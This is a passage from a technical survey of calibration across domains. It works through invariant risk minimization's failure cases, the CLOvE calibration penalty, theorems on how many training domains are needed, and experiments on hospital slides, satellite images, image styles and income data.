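The cross term vanishes because $Y-g(f)$ averages zero at every value of $f$. The last term can't be negative, so the correction never raises the error.

For example, a predictor that gives 0.6 to patients with a shadow and 0.4 to the rest is invariant, but its predictions are too close to 0.5. Replacing 0.6 with 0.75 and 0.4 with 0.25 calibrates it at every hospital and lowers its squared error from 0.21 to 0.1875. The mark-only predictor can't be corrected this way, because its 0.85 would have to become 0.9 at hospital 1 and 0.8 at hospital 2, and $g$ can assign it only one value. Wu and colleagues later proved an approximate version of this equivalence.

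### Invariant risk minimization and its shortcut

Invariant risk minimization minimizes the total loss over the training domains. To enforce invariance, it requires that a single rule $w$ for turning the summary $\Phi(X)$ into a prediction achieve the lowest loss of any such rule in each domain.

The condition is hard to enforce, because each change to $\Phi$ requires finding the best rule in every domain again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version called IRMv1. It lets $f$ be the whole predictor, multiplies it by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalizes any domain in which a different $w$ would lower the loss $R_e$:

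$$\min_f\;\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers still use this method, for instance in the text classification study *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026).

For squared error, the penalty is zero if

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\,f(X)\,(f(X)-Y)\,]=0\quad\text{in every training domain } e.$$

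This condition is much weaker than calibration, because it requires only that multiplying all the predictions by the same factor would not improve them. No function applied to a calibrated predictor's predictions can improve them, because each prediction already equals the average outcome among the cases that receive it.

The weaker condition is enough at the two training hospitals above, and a sufficiently strong penalty leads IRMv1 to the shadow-only predictor. But the result changes if the shadow is more reliable. Suppose the shadow disagrees with the diagnosis for only 10% of patients, while the mark disagrees for 20% at hospital 1 and 25% at hospital 2.

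To see what happens, code yes as $+1$ and no as $-1$ for both features and the diagnosis. A predictor that treats yes and no symmetrically has the form $f=a\cdot\text{shadow}+b\cdot\text{mark}$, and its output $f$ corresponds to a probability of $(1+f)/2$. Write $r_e$ for the correlation between mark and diagnosis, which is 0.6 at hospital 1 and 0.5 at hospital 2. The correlation between shadow and diagnosis is 0.8, so the penalty is zero if

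$$a^2+b^2+1.6\,r_e\,ab=0.8\,a+r_e\,b$$

at both hospitals. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $1.6\,ab=b$. One possibility is $b=0$, which gives either the constant prediction of 0.5 or the correct predictor with $a=0.8$. The other is $a=0.625$, which gives $b=\pm0.331$. IRMv1 therefore accepts two predictors that use the mark. The one with positive $b$ has a lower training error than the shadow-only predictor, so IRMv1 chooses it when the penalty is very strong.

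| Patient has | Prediction | Rate at hospital 1 | Rate at hospital 2 | Rate at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and mark | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.500 |
| Shadow only | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.750 | 0.988 |
| Mark only | 0.353 | 0.308 | 0.250 | 0.012 |
| Neither | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.500 |

The table shows that this predictor isn't calibrated at either training hospital. The penalty doesn't detect the errors because it weights them by the prediction, and the weighted errors cancel. At hospital 2, the two features agree for 70% of patients, whose predictions are slightly too extreme. They disagree for the other 30%, whose predictions are much too cautious. The weighted errors for these two groups are $0.70\times0.956\times0.027=0.018$ and $0.30\times0.294\times(-0.206)=-0.018$.

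When the groups are hospitals, this weighted error is also the extra quantity that Gopalan and colleagues check in degree-2 multicalibration. The average prediction is also correct at both hospitals, so the same wrong predictor would satisfy degree-2 multicalibration.

At the new hospital, where the mark disagrees for 90% of patients, the squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.09 for the shadow-only predictor and 0.15 for an ordinary predictor fitted to the pooled data. (The paper reports the equivalent of 0.14 for the ordinary predictor, but the predictions it lists give 0.15.) So the method meant to remove the spurious feature relies on it more than ordinary training does, and a stronger penalty makes it rely on the feature even more.

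Adding training hospitals doesn't help if the mark disagrees for less than about 28% of patients at each one. In Léon Bottou's general solution, the extra predictors exist only if the shadow's error rate is below 14.64% (or above 85.36%, where the shadow is just as informative in reverse). With logistic loss, the same failure occurs for error rates below about 7.7%. In experiments with neural networks and coloured digits, IRMv1 also lost its advantage in the failure case, but did no worse than ordinary training.

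### What calibration accepts

There are four combinations of shadow and mark, and a predictor divides them into sets that receive the same prediction. If it is calibrated on both training hospitals, each set must have the same disease rate at both. Of the 15 possible non-empty sets, only five have a rate that doesn't depend on how often the mark is wrong:

- everyone with a shadow, with a rate of 0.9;
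- everyone without a shadow, with a rate of 0.1;
- everyone whose two features agree, with a rate of 0.5;
- everyone whose two features disagree, with a rate of 0.5;
- all patients, with a rate of 0.5.

A predictor calibrated on both hospitals can therefore only separate patients by the shadow or give everybody 0.5. Separating them by whether the features agree would also give everybody 0.5. The shadow-only predictor has the lower error, so it is the best such predictor. The same argument works for the original error rates, with 0.75 and 0.25 in place of 0.9 and 0.1.

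Wald and colleagues turn this into a training penalty called CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments). Among symmetric predictors like those above, the penalty is zero only if the predictor is calibrated on every training domain. Since a predictor that always outputs 0.5 also has zero penalty, they combine the penalty with an ordinary loss that rewards accuracy.

### Mixtures of domains and beyond

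Suppose the target is a mixture of the training domains, with a share $\lambda_e$ of its patients coming from domain $e$. For every predicted value $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\big]=\sum_e\lambda_e\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\big].$$

If the predictor is calibrated on every training domain, every term on the right is zero, so the left side is zero too. If it is only approximately calibrated, the left side is an average of the domains' errors, so it can't be larger than the largest of them.

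The equation doesn't require the weights to be positive. Wald and colleagues note that calibration carries over to any linear combination of the training domains that is a genuine population. In the two-feature example, the mark disagrees for 90% of patients at the new hospital, and $0.9=8\times0.2-7\times0.1$, so the new hospital's population is eight times that of hospital 2 minus seven times that of hospital 1. A predictor exactly calibrated on both training hospitals is therefore calibrated at the new one, even though the mark usually agrees at the training hospitals and usually disagrees at the new one.

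Small errors, however, can grow by a factor of up to $8+7=15$. The mark-only predictor was 0.05 too low at hospital 1 and 0.05 too high at hospital 2, so it was $15\times0.05=0.75$ too high at the new hospital. An analyst who looked only at the training hospitals might have accepted an error of 0.05.

Extrapolation also amplifies sampling noise. If 1,000 patients at each training hospital receive the prediction 0.75, the standard error of each hospital's observed disease rate is about 1.4 percentage points. Extrapolated to the new hospital, the standard error is about 15 points. It would then be hard to tell from the training data whether a predictor is calibrated at the new hospital or off by 10 points.

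A method that enforces exact invariance does even worse. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* considers three domains in which the stable feature is wrong 25% of the time and the spurious feature is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. If the stable feature's error rates change to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the spurious feature's to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%, as they might in a finite sample, then only the constant prediction exactly satisfies the condition behind IRMv1.

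For targets that aren't combinations of the training domains, calibration carries over only if something links the new domain to the old ones. The same paper gives an example with infinitely many training domains, in which the mark's error rate varies from 0 to 30% while the shadow's stays at 10%. Beyond these domains, the mark's error rate stays at 30% and the shadow's rises from 10% towards 100%. The domains change gradually throughout, but the shadow's loss of reliability can't be predicted from any amount of training data.

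The paper also proves that almost any two domains are enough to find all the invariant predictors if the features and outcomes take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of a parameter. An analytic function's values over any short range determine it everywhere. The assumption about the probabilities is hard to check for real hospitals, which don't come with such a formula.

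A predictor can stay calibrated in every domain and still become less useful. Another of the paper's examples has two features with three values each, and either feature alone supports calibrated predictions of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 in every domain. Their joint relation to the outcome changes between domains, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them. One feature takes its middle value more often in some domains than in others. If that value is rare in the training domains, a predictor based on this feature has the lower training error and is chosen. In the most extreme new domains, nearly everyone has the middle value, so the predictor gives nearly everyone 0.5, which is calibrated but hardly better than a constant prediction.

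### How many domains a linear model needs

Wald and colleagues prove that, if the data follow a simple model, calibration on the training domains can extend to domains that are not combinations of them. In each domain, a share $\eta$ of patients has the disease, and the features of sick and healthy patients follow normal distributions. The stable features have the same distributions in every domain. In domain $i$, the $d$ spurious features have covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, and their means differ by $\mu_i$ between sick and healthy patients. The predictor computes a linear score $S=w\cdot X$ and converts it to a probability.

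Write $m_i$ for the difference in average score between sick and healthy patients in domain $i$, and $s_i^2$ for the variance of the score within each group. Comparing the two normal distributions gives the log-odds of disease for a patient with score $S$:

$$\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{m_i}{s_i^2}\,S .$$

The predictor maps each score to the same probability in every domain, so it can be calibrated on all of them only if $m_i/s_i^2$ is the same in each.

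Suppose a predictor gives weight 1 to each of two features, one stable and one spurious. The stable feature has a mean difference of 1 and a variance of 1 in every domain. The spurious feature's mean difference and variance are both 1 in one domain and both 2 in another. The ratio of the score's mean difference to its variance is then $2/2$ in the first domain and $3/3$ in the second, so the predictor can be calibrated on both even though it uses the spurious feature. In a new domain where the spurious feature has a mean difference of $-1$ and a variance of 1, the ratio is $0/2$, and the score has no relation to the disease.

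A third training domain can expose this predictor, but not every domain will do. With a mean difference of 2 and a variance of 1, the ratio is $3/2$, so calibration fails. With a mean difference and a variance of 3, the ratio is $4/4$, and the third domain adds nothing. The condition that excludes such coincidences is called general position. It requires that for every nonzero vector $x$ of length $d$, the vectors

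$$\begin{bmatrix}\Sigma_i x+\mu_i\\ 1\end{bmatrix}$$

from all training domains together span $d+1$ dimensions. For a single spurious feature, this means that the domains don't all lie on one sloping line when plotted by variance and mean difference, as 1 and 1, 2 and 2, and 3 and 3 do.

By the theorem, a linear predictor that is calibrated on more than $2d$ training domains in general position gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. It therefore stays calibrated in every domain of the model, however much the means and covariances of the spurious features change. With ten spurious features, the condition requires at least 21 domains. A constant predictor also satisfies the theorem, so calibration on all the domains again does not guarantee accuracy.

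The factor of two comes from counting equations in the proof. For a given $x$, general position fails only if $k-d$ equations hold, where $k$ is the number of domains. Since $x$ has $d$ entries, some $x$ usually satisfies all the equations if there are at most $d$ of them. When $k>2d$, there are more than $d$, so almost every choice of domains is in general position. Fewer domains may well be enough. Calibration gives $k$ equations in $d+1$ unknowns, the spurious weights and one constant, so $d+2$ domains should usually rule out a spurious solution. Wald and colleagues prove that $d+2$ domains suffice when the spurious features are uncorrelated and have equal variances within each domain, so 12 domains are enough for ten such features.

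In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied this special case for invariant risk minimization. They found that the method recovers the correct predictor if there are more domains than spurious features, so 11 domains are enough for ten spurious features. With fewer domains, its solution relies on spurious features, and some predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

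Other methods need fewer domains in related models. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) compares the average features of each class across domains, so each domain supplies information once per class. With two classes and ten spurious features, six domains are enough. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) describes an algorithm that needs a number of domains that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. Even many domains may not be enough if two kinds of mark always change together from hospital to hospital, because the data then don't show what happens when only one changes. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) therefore requires variation in every spurious direction.

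Wald and colleagues' second theorem concerns a numerical outcome that depends linearly on $d_c$ causal features. The distribution of these features may differ between domains, and the way the $d$ spurious features depend on the outcome also varies. Calibration here means that the predicted mean and variance are both correct. If a linear predictor is calibrated on more than $\max(d_c+2,\,d)$ domains, and some conditions that exclude coincidences hold, it must give the spurious features zero weight and the causal features their true weights. For five causal and ten spurious features, this requires at least 11 domains. Unlike in the first theorem, a constant prediction can't be calibrated on every domain, because the average outcome differs between domains.

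### Where the theory stops

Both theorems assume unlimited data from each domain and a linear predictor. A more flexible predictor can use features that identify the hospital. Suppose each X-ray shows the brand of the scanner, and each training hospital uses a different brand. With the original error rates, a predictor could assign 0.9 to marked patients and 0.1 to unmarked patients at hospital 1, and 0.8 and 0.2 at hospital 2. It is calibrated at both hospitals because no predicted value occurs at both. Its average squared error is 0.125, compared with 0.1875 for the shadow-only predictor, so training would select it. If the new hospital used either brand, the predictor would be off by 0.8 or 0.7, depending on the brand.

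Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a similar result for invariant risk minimization with nonlinear predictors. They construct a predictor that nearly matches the best invariant predictor on the training domains but behaves like an ordinary predictor on domains sufficiently different from them. Its accuracy is close to zero where the spurious correlations are reversed.

A predictor can also be calibrated in every training domain and still use a spurious feature if the stable feature is perfectly informative. Suppose the disease is present exactly when some measurement is positive, and the measurement is never between $-1$ and 1. Adding half of a spurious feature that stays between $-1$ and 1 never changes the sign, so a predictor based on the sign of the sum makes no mistakes and is calibrated in every such domain. It fails once the spurious feature takes larger values. *Invariance Principle Meets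 Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) gives a classification example of this kind in which even infinitely many training domains don't remove the spurious feature. The first theorem excludes such cases by assuming normal distributions, under which the features of sick and healthy patients always overlap.

Wald and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden variables and that the hospital affects the outcome only through the recorded causes. In the two-feature example, half of the patients have the disease at every hospital. Suppose only 20% of the new hospital's patients had it, and the shadow were still missing in 25% of sick patients and present in 25% of healthy ones. Then 43% of patients with a shadow would have the disease, not the predicted 75%. The same symptom can therefore support different predictions at different hospitals, even if the disease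 produces it in the same way everywhere.

Sometimes no predictor can be calibrated on all the training domains. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of recorded features, but 30% of patients have the disease at one and 50% at the other, perhaps because of an unrecorded exposure. Any predictor that uses only these features has the same average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ at both hospitals, but calibration requires this average to be 0.3 at the first and 0.5 at the second. The ECE at each hospital is at least the gap between the average prediction and the disease rate, so the two ECEs add up to at least 0.2. At least one hospital must therefore have an ECE of 0.1 or more, regardless of training method or sample size.

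## Tests on unseen hospitals, regions and image styles

The theorems on multi-domain calibration assume unlimited data and linear predictors, so only experiments can show whether the idea works for neural networks trained on real images. In 2021 Wald and colleagues proposed three practical methods and tested them on slides from a new hospital, satellite images from later years and coloured digits. Their main results concern accuracy, but other researchers have measured calibration on unseen domains.

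### Choosing a model by its calibration

The simplest method is to choose among existing models. The analyst recalibrates each candidate with isotonic regression and discards those whose accuracy on held-out data from the training domains falls below a threshold. The analyst then picks the remaining model with the lowest average ECE across the training domains. Recalibrating first keeps the analyst from rejecting an invariant predictor that a single correction would calibrate in every domain.

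Wald and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green digits in which the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain. They trained 100 models with each of three methods: ordinary training, IRMv1 and their own penalty, CLOvE. Across all the models, accuracy on the unseen domain had a correlation of −0.92 with average ECE on the training domains and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty.

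In one version of the test, shape and colour have the same error rates as the shadow and the mark in the original two-feature example, so shape alone gives 75% accuracy. The model with the best validation accuracy scored 85.4% on the training domains and 11.0% on the test domain. Choosing the model with the lowest ECE among those above an accuracy threshold, set below 75%, gave 65.0% on the test domain. Test accuracy dropped sharply when the threshold was above 75%, which excludes every model that relies on shape alone. With a real dataset, the analyst wouldn't know that limit.

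### Correcting for the worst domain

The second method corrects the predictions of a trained model. Ordinary isotonic regression, fitted to pooled data, can leave errors in each domain that cancel in the pool. Wald and colleagues instead look for the nondecreasing function $z$ that minimizes the squared error in the worst domain:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\;\max_{e}\;\frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\big(z(f_{e,i})-y_{e,i}\big)^2 .$$

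Here $f_{e,i}$ and $y_{e,i}$ are the prediction and outcome for case $i$ in domain $e$, which has $N_e$ held-out cases. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

The domain with the largest squared error isn't always the one with the worst calibration. Suppose a model gives every patient the same score, and half of the patients are ill at one hospital and 90% at another. With equal numbers of patients from each, the score that minimizes the pooled squared error is 0.7, which is off by 0.2 at both hospitals. The score that minimizes the larger of the two hospitals' squared errors is 0.5, which is right at the first hospital and off by 0.4 at the second. This happens because outcomes at the first hospital are harder to predict, so its squared error is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and higher at any other score.

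### Training with a calibration penalty

CLOvE, the third method, changes what the model learns. It adds up, over the training domains, a calibration penalty that Kumar and others had designed for a single population. Let $q_i$ be the model's confidence in its own answer for case $i$, meaning the larger of $f(x_i)$ and $1-f(x_i)$. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $m_e$ cases $D_e$ from domain $e$, the penalty is

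$$r(f)=\sum_{e}\frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j\in D_e}(c_i-q_i)(c_j-q_j)\,k(q_i,q_j),\qquad k(q,q')=\exp\!\big(-2.5\,(q-q')^2\big).$$

The kernel $k$ equals 1 for two cases with the same confidence and shrinks as their confidences move apart. If the model is overconfident, $c-q$ is negative on average among cases of similar confidence, so multiplying the values of $c-q$ for two such cases gives a positive product on average, and the penalty rises. The penalty needs no bins and changes smoothly with the confidences, so ordinary training can reduce it.

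This kernel is wide, so the penalty does little to discourage errors in opposite directions. Suppose half of the cases have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.6. If both confidences are 0.1 too high, the penalty is about 0.009 in a large sample. If one is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the penalty is only about 0.001, although the ECE is 0.1 either way.

Measuring confidence instead of the predicted probability also hides some errors. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.9 for half of the patients and 0.1 for the other half, but 80% of the first group and none of the second are ill. Both predictions are 0.1 too high. The model's confidence is 0.9 for everyone, and its answers are right 80% of the time in the first group and 100% in the second. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so the penalty is zero.

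On coloured digits, CLOvE worked best in settings where IRMv1 fails in theory. In one such test, colour was the stable feature and shape the spurious one, and most models trained with CLOvE came close to the loss of the best invariant predictor. When shape was stable and colour spurious, CLOvE had trouble finding the best invariant predictor. The networks misread digits at a rate close to the stable feature's 5% error rate.

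### Accuracy at a fifth hospital

Wald and colleagues tested on real images from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose training and test data come from different places, times or groups of people. One task is to decide whether a patch of lymph node tissue contains a tumour. The models trained on slides from four Dutch hospitals and were tested on those from a fifth, which looked the most distinctive. Another task is to classify satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions.

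The researchers first trained each model with ordinary training, IRMv1 or DeepCORAL, which makes the features' means and covariances similar across domains. They then applied a correction. For CLOvE, they trained a small network with three hidden layers on the features the model had already learned. The table gives the mean accuracy over four runs, in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

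| Task and first training | No correction | Pooled isotonic | Worst-domain isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, ordinary | 66.66 (14.4) | 71.23 (8.9) | 71.22 (8.6) | 75.75 (4.9) |
| Tumours, DeepCORAL | 72.44 (4.4) | 75.97 (5.4) | 76.80 (6.5) | 79.96 (3.9) |
| Tumours, IRMv1 | 70.87 (6.8) | 73.25 (6.6) | 73.40 (6.9) | 73.95 (6.1) |
| Satellite, ordinary | 32.63 (1.6) | 33.09 (2.1) | 37.19 (3.5) | 44.16 (1.8) |
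| Satellite, DeepCORAL | 31.73 (1.0) | 31.75 (1.0) | 33.86 (1.6) | 40.05 (0.9) |
| Satellite, IRMv1 | 31.33 (1.2) | 31.81 (1.6) | 34.41 (1.5) | 42.24 (1.4) |

After ordinary training, CLOvE added 11.5 points on satellite images, much more than the standard error of about 1.2 (assuming independent runs). Its gain on tumour slides is less certain, at 9.1 points with a standard error of about 7.6. Pooled isotonic regression, which ignores the domains, achieved half of the gain on tumour slides. It can do this by moving the threshold at which the model switches from "no tumour" to "tumour". Fitting it to the worst domain added almost nothing on these slides.

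The corrections also used labelled data that the original models had not been trained on. For the tumour task, they used 60,000 patches, 15,000 from each of the four training hospitals. Isotonic regression can only remap the model's scores, but CLOvE trains several new layers on these patches. The comparison doesn't include the same layers trained on the same patches without the penalty, so it can't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of additional training.

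In a third task, detecting toxic online comments, CLOvE raised average accuracy across groups from 63.65% to 80.39%, while pooled isotonic regression alone reached 76.98%. The groups were comments that mention particular religions, races, genders or sexual orientations, and all of them also occur in the training data. The satellite result has a similar limitation, because the data is split by year even though the worst region is labeled "unseen" in the paper's table.

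More importantly, these results measure accuracy in the new domains, not calibration. Wald and colleagues found that models with a lower ECE on the training hospitals tended to be more accurate at the fifth hospital. But accuracy in a new domain doesn't ensure calibration there, as *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) found for models that combine inputs such as video and sound.

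### Temperatures learned from several domains

Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, measured calibration on unseen image styles. Their methods build on temperature scaling. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling first divides the scores by a number $T$, giving $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$, and chooses $T$ to fit labelled held-out data. With two classes whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 88% at $T=1$ and 73% at $T=2$. The order of the classes doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. ECE here compares the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right.

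Gong and colleagues' simplest method fits one temperature to pooled images from several calibration domains, which weren't used to train the classifier. A second method sorts these images into eight or nine clusters by their features and fits a temperature to each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. A third method fits a linear regression that predicts a cluster's temperature from its average features, then applies it to each new image. They also tested an average of the three.

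The tests used two collections of pictures of objects. Office-Home has 65 classes in four styles, from clip art to photographs. The classifier was trained on one style, the calibrator on two others, and the test used the fourth. DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles, of which two were used for training, three for calibration and one for testing. The table shows ECE in percentage points, averaged over all the ways of assigning styles to training, calibration and testing.

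| Calibration | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.66 | 16.99 |
| One temperature, from training styles | 10.45 | 16.93 |
| One temperature, from calibration styles | 6.80 | 7.83 |
| Nearest cluster | 6.98 | 6.44 |
| Regression | 6.94 | 9.34 |
| Average of the three methods | 6.53 | 6.66 |
| One temperature, from labelled target images | 3.94 | 2.00 |

Calibrating on the training styles didn't reduce calibration error, and on Office-Home it increased it. Adding other styles to the calibration data cut the error by about a third on Office-Home and by more than half on DomainNet. A calibrator with labelled images from the target style still did much better. But the gain may not depend on having several styles. A classifier is usually less accurate on any style it hasn't seen, so calibrating on even one new style might have lowered its confidence.

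The error bound that Gong and colleagues derive grows with the variance of the density ratio between target and calibration data, so it is smaller for targets that resemble the calibration styles. Their results on Office-Home are consistent with this. With a single temperature fitted on the calibration styles, ECE was 4.21 for art, which lies between clip art and photographs in realism, but 9.96 for clip art and 7.47 for photographs. The uncalibrated model did better on photographs, with an ECE of 4.92. It is hard to calibrate for an extreme style using the others, much as extrapolating beyond the training hospitals magnified small calibration errors in the theory.

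Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, start from the domains themselves instead of clusters. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature to labelled data from each calibration domain.
2. Label every image in a domain with that domain's temperature, and fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the image's features.
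3. Use the regression to predict a temperature for each new image, without needing to know its domain.

They compared this with a single temperature fitted to the pooled domains. The table gives the average ECE on unseen domains, in percentage points, for some of the networks they tested.

| Images and network | No calibration | One temperature | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs, ResNet-50 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
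| Corrupted photographs, ViT-Base | 4.09 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| Cells, ResNet-50 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| Landmarks, ResNet-50 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The results on cell images are the strongest evidence, because the images come from separate laboratory experiments, four for calibration and 14 for testing, and because the other two networks improved by similar amounts. The error on the unseen experiments was still nearly twice the 2.85 points on new images from the four calibration experiments.

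The test on corrupted photographs is easier than it looks because the new domains lie between the old ones. Yu and colleagues calibrated on clean images and on corruptions of severity 1 and 5, then tested on the same kinds of corruption at severities 2 to 4. For the landmark photographs, where each domain is one contributor's collection, some of the measured error may be noise. The smallest domains have about 300 photographs, sorted into 20 bins. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidence scores were spread evenly across the bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 8 points in such a domain.

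On all three datasets, the multi-domain method beat the single temperature in more than half of the unseen domains and did slightly worse in the rest. It helped most where the single temperature left an ECE above 8 points. The theorem in the same paper bounds the error on a new domain by the error on the calibration domains, plus the distance from the new domain to the nearest mixture of them, plus a term that measures how well any one calibrator could work on both. Computing that last term requires labels from the new domain.

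### Whether the early gains held

Newer tests only partly support these gains and weaken the case for choosing models by calibration. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, applied a version of the rule to 540 training runs on three image collections. From the 51 saved versions of the model in each run, they kept those within half a percentage point of the best accuracy on the training domains, then ranked them by a combination of calibration error and log loss. Unlike Wald and colleagues, they didn't recalibrate the candidates first, and they chose only among versions from the same run.

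They had used one of the collections to develop the rule. On the other two, the rule lowered the average calibration error in the unseen domain, and accuracy rose by 0.2 points (95% interval −0.06 to 0.50). But their version of ECE averages squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, which makes the remaining error look small. The square root of that average, which gives the typical gap, fell from about 16.6 to 15.7 points on Office-Home and from 30.2 to 29.8 on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs. In 76 of the 540 runs, the rule lowered accuracy on the unseen domain by at least one point.

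In the same study, choosing models by ECE alone, without the accuracy threshold, picked the completely untrained model in 94% of the Office-Home runs, with an accuracy of 2.55% on the unseen style. An untrained network spreads its probability over the 65 classes, so it is well calibrated but useless, much like a constant prediction.

Some newer evidence also supports training calibrators on several domains. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates whether an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, has succeeded. On tasks from GAIA, an AI assistant benchmark not used to train the calibrators, training on a mix of domains gave an ECE of 0.118 to 0.128, compared with about 0.255 for calibrators trained on knowledge tasks or reasoning tasks alone. However, the mixed calibrator's squared error was 0.245 to 0.250, little or no better than the 0.250 that would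 result from giving every task a 50% chance of success. Its estimates therefore did little to distinguish successful tasks from failed ones, although they were much better calibrated than the others.

The broadest recent comparison on images is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), who trained 420 models for eight tasks, including the tumour slides. They left out methods that need several labelled domains, and they consider it highly impractical to require several domains that represent the coming shift. For single models, temperature scaling worked well under shift if the calibration data included some unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. It was then at least as good as a method designed specifically for shifts, but it often worsened calibration on the original population.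 Averaging the predictions of several models also helped, and it worked better when each model was calibrated before averaging, without the textures.

Roschewitz and colleagues also compared models trained from scratch with models fine-tuned from foundation models, which are pretrained on large, general datasets. The fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift whichever correction they used. A better starting model leaves less calibration error to correct, which may be why Yu and colleagues' multi-domain method barely improved ViT-Base.

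Pretraining doesn't remove the problem, however. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that standard corrections greatly improved the calibration of recent image models under mild corruption but could worsen it when the shift was severe. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of foundation models for satellite images, calibration on clean images poorly predicted calibration after a shift. Models pretrained on satellite images had a higher ECE and were more overconfident than the others in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. The paper doesn't establish whether this was because of the satellite data or because the other models had seen more artificially altered images in training.

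Probability estimates can also be too low on new domains. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a model that watches a robot and estimates the probability that its task is complete. The ECE was 0.032 on a familiar type of robot and 0.148 on unseen domains, where the estimates were often too low. A correction learned from domains where a model was overconfident could make such errors worse. The paper recommends checking the model on labelled cases from the new domain before setting the probability threshold for counting an attempt as a success.

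## Income prediction when the relation between features and outcome changes

In California, people who work longer hours usually earn more, but the link varies by occupation. The correlation between weekly hours and income is 0.38 in science professions, 0.51 in protective services and 0.59 in education. In the military it is −0.30, although average incomes in the four fields are all between $45,000 and $48,000. A model that learns from the first three fields that long hours go with high pay will therefore predict soldiers' incomes badly. Wu and colleagues use these data to test a form of multicalibration designed for such concept shifts, in which the group functions may depend on the outcome as well as the features.

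### Weights that depend on the outcome

To turn a source average into a target average under concept shift, the weight of a case must depend on its outcome too:

$$h(x,y)=\frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\cdot\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)} .$$

The first factor is the density ratio from the earlier sections. The second is always 1 under covariate shift. With this weight, the usual step works for any shift, provided the source contains every combination of features and outcome found in the target:

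$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[h(X,Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\big]=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\big].$$

In the first section's example of concept shift, the outcome rate in the second group fell from 0.8 to 0.5. The weight is $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for people with the outcome and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for those without it. Among people with the prediction 0.8, the weighted source error is $0.8\times0.625\times0.2-0.2\times2.5\times0.8=-0.3$, which is the predictor's error in the target. Weighting by a function of the features alone could not have revealed this error, because the prediction is correct in the source. But whoever chooses the audited class has to include this weight, and so has to know roughly which shifts to expect.

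Several training domains can supply that knowledge. In the original two-feature hospital example, a technician's mark contradicts the diagnosis for 10% of patients at hospital 1 and 20% at hospital 2, so for 15% in the pooled data. Reweighting the pooled data to match hospital 1 gives patients whose mark contradicts their diagnosis a weight of $0.10/0.15=0.67$ and the rest a weight of $0.90/0.85=1.06$. For hospital 2, the weights are 1.33 and 0.94. These weights depend on the diagnosis, which isn't yet known for a new patient, but the audit uses only training cases, whose diagnoses are known. When the mark-only predictor outputs 0.85, its weighted error for hospital 1 is 0.05, the same gap that a separate check of that hospital would find.

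### What relabelling can't improve

Wu and colleagues measure multicalibration error by squaring the weighted error at each predicted value and averaging over the source. Suppose this error is at most $\alpha$ for every density ratio in the class. Then on every target $P$ covered by the class, the predictor's squared error $R_P$ satisfies

$$R_P(f)\;\le\;\min_g R_P(g\circ f)+2\sqrt{\alpha}.$$

Here $g$ is any relabelling, a function that replaces each predicted value with another. For $\alpha=0.0001$, no relabelling can lower the squared error by more than 0.02. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the largest possible reduction equals the average squared calibration error in the target, which is at most $\sqrt\alpha$.

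The guarantee rules out predictors like the mark-only predictor. At the new hospital, where the mark usually contradicts the diagnosis, relabelling that predictor's outputs would cut its squared error from 0.65 to 0.09. The shadow-only predictor is calibrated there, so relabelling can't improve it.

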